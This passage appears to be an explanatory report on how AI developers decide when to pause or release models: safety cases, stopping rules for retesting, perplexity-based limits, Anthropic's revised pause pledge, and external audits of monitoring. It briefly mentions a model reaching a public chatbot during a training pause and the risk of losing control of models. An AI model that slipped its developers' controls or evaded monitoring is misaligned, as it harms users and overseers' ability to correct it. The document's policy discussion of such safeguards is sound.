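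Another option is to apply strict caution only to certain kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five conditions that a risk should meet before the company tracks it closely: plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A chatbot's poor film suggestions meet almost none of these conditions, so developers can correct them after release.

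Developers also need to decide beforehand what evidence would justify expanding access. OpenAI told Fortune that it would widen access to Astra's cybersecurity abilities once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". The company may have precise internal criteria, but outsiders can't check whether a model has met a standard this vague.

A stopping rule should also limit how many times a developer can retest a model after it fails. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test. If the developer keeps making small adjustments that don't fix the problem and retesting, the model has a more than 50% chance of passing within fourteen attempts, assuming the attempts are independent.

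In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers across the industry agree on capability limits. They would not cross these limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached "a certain concrete milestone", as *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reported. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token on average.

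Perplexity has weaknesses as a common measure. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is also an average over many tokens, so it can indicate when a model needs closer examination but not how often the model will fail badly.

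### Written arguments for safety

In safety-critical industries, a company may have to set out its evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because evidence that a model is safe for 100 trained testers with limited permissions may be weak evidence that it is safe for a million people who can connect it to their email.

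On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term aim. It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody fully foresaw. Of the reasons OpenAI gave in 2026, this is the closest to unpredictability in general, but it doesn't concern sensitivity to small input changes.

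*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes how the reviews would work. A colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds in time to a high-priority alert during training, the run pauses automatically. This process is stricter than the one in the Preparedness Framework, under which an advisory group recommends safeguards and OpenAI's leadership can reject its advice.

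The guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after one of them reached a public chatbot, and it published the guidelines during that pause. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider, and any research task in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case.

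### Competitors who may not wait

A developer that waits may be overtaken by a less careful one. Anthropic gave this as one reason for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped an earlier promise to pause. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that the company would no longer stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that if one company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

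The company's other reason was that tests could not settle whether some models close to its thresholds had crossed them. According to TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026), the biology tests could neither rule out a high risk nor prove one, which made the thresholds a poor basis for public agreement. OpenAI faced similar uncertainty about Astra in August and treated the model as though it might have crossed the threshold. So uncertain tests don't by themselves lead to caution, and a policy has to specify what the company will do when the result is unclear.

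Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October 2026 the company completed an automated system that looks for ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The system was one of the new policy's goals and was due by January 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomes the company's openness about the policy change but argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes future agreements between developers harder.

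Kaplan's argument assumes that rivals would not slow down too and that having a careful company in the lead reduces the total risk. Both assumptions are hard to establish, and the second is doubtful if each release also attracts money and competitors. The 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* described this worry among OpenAI's critics, who thought that even harmless chatbots shortened the time left to prepare for dangerous AI.

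Competition is a weaker argument against limited release than against a pause in research. Anthropic and OpenAI kept developing models while restricting who could use Mythos Preview and Astra's cybersecurity tools. But commercial pressure can also affect testing. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring new models during tests. They were told that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times report reprinted by DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. OpenAI responded that it takes such concerns seriously but needs to improve its security faster.

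Some developers have slowed down without a binding agreement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the September pause as a real competitive disadvantage, which the company accepted without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. InfoCom reported that Anthropic delayed the first phase of training for new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that the Trump administration and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, oppose a general slowdown.

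An agreement to wait is more useful if outsiders can check that companies keep to it. In November OpenAI agreed to give four independent organisations access to its internal models and systems (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). One of them, METR, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. A legal requirement would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting, at least among the companies it covered.
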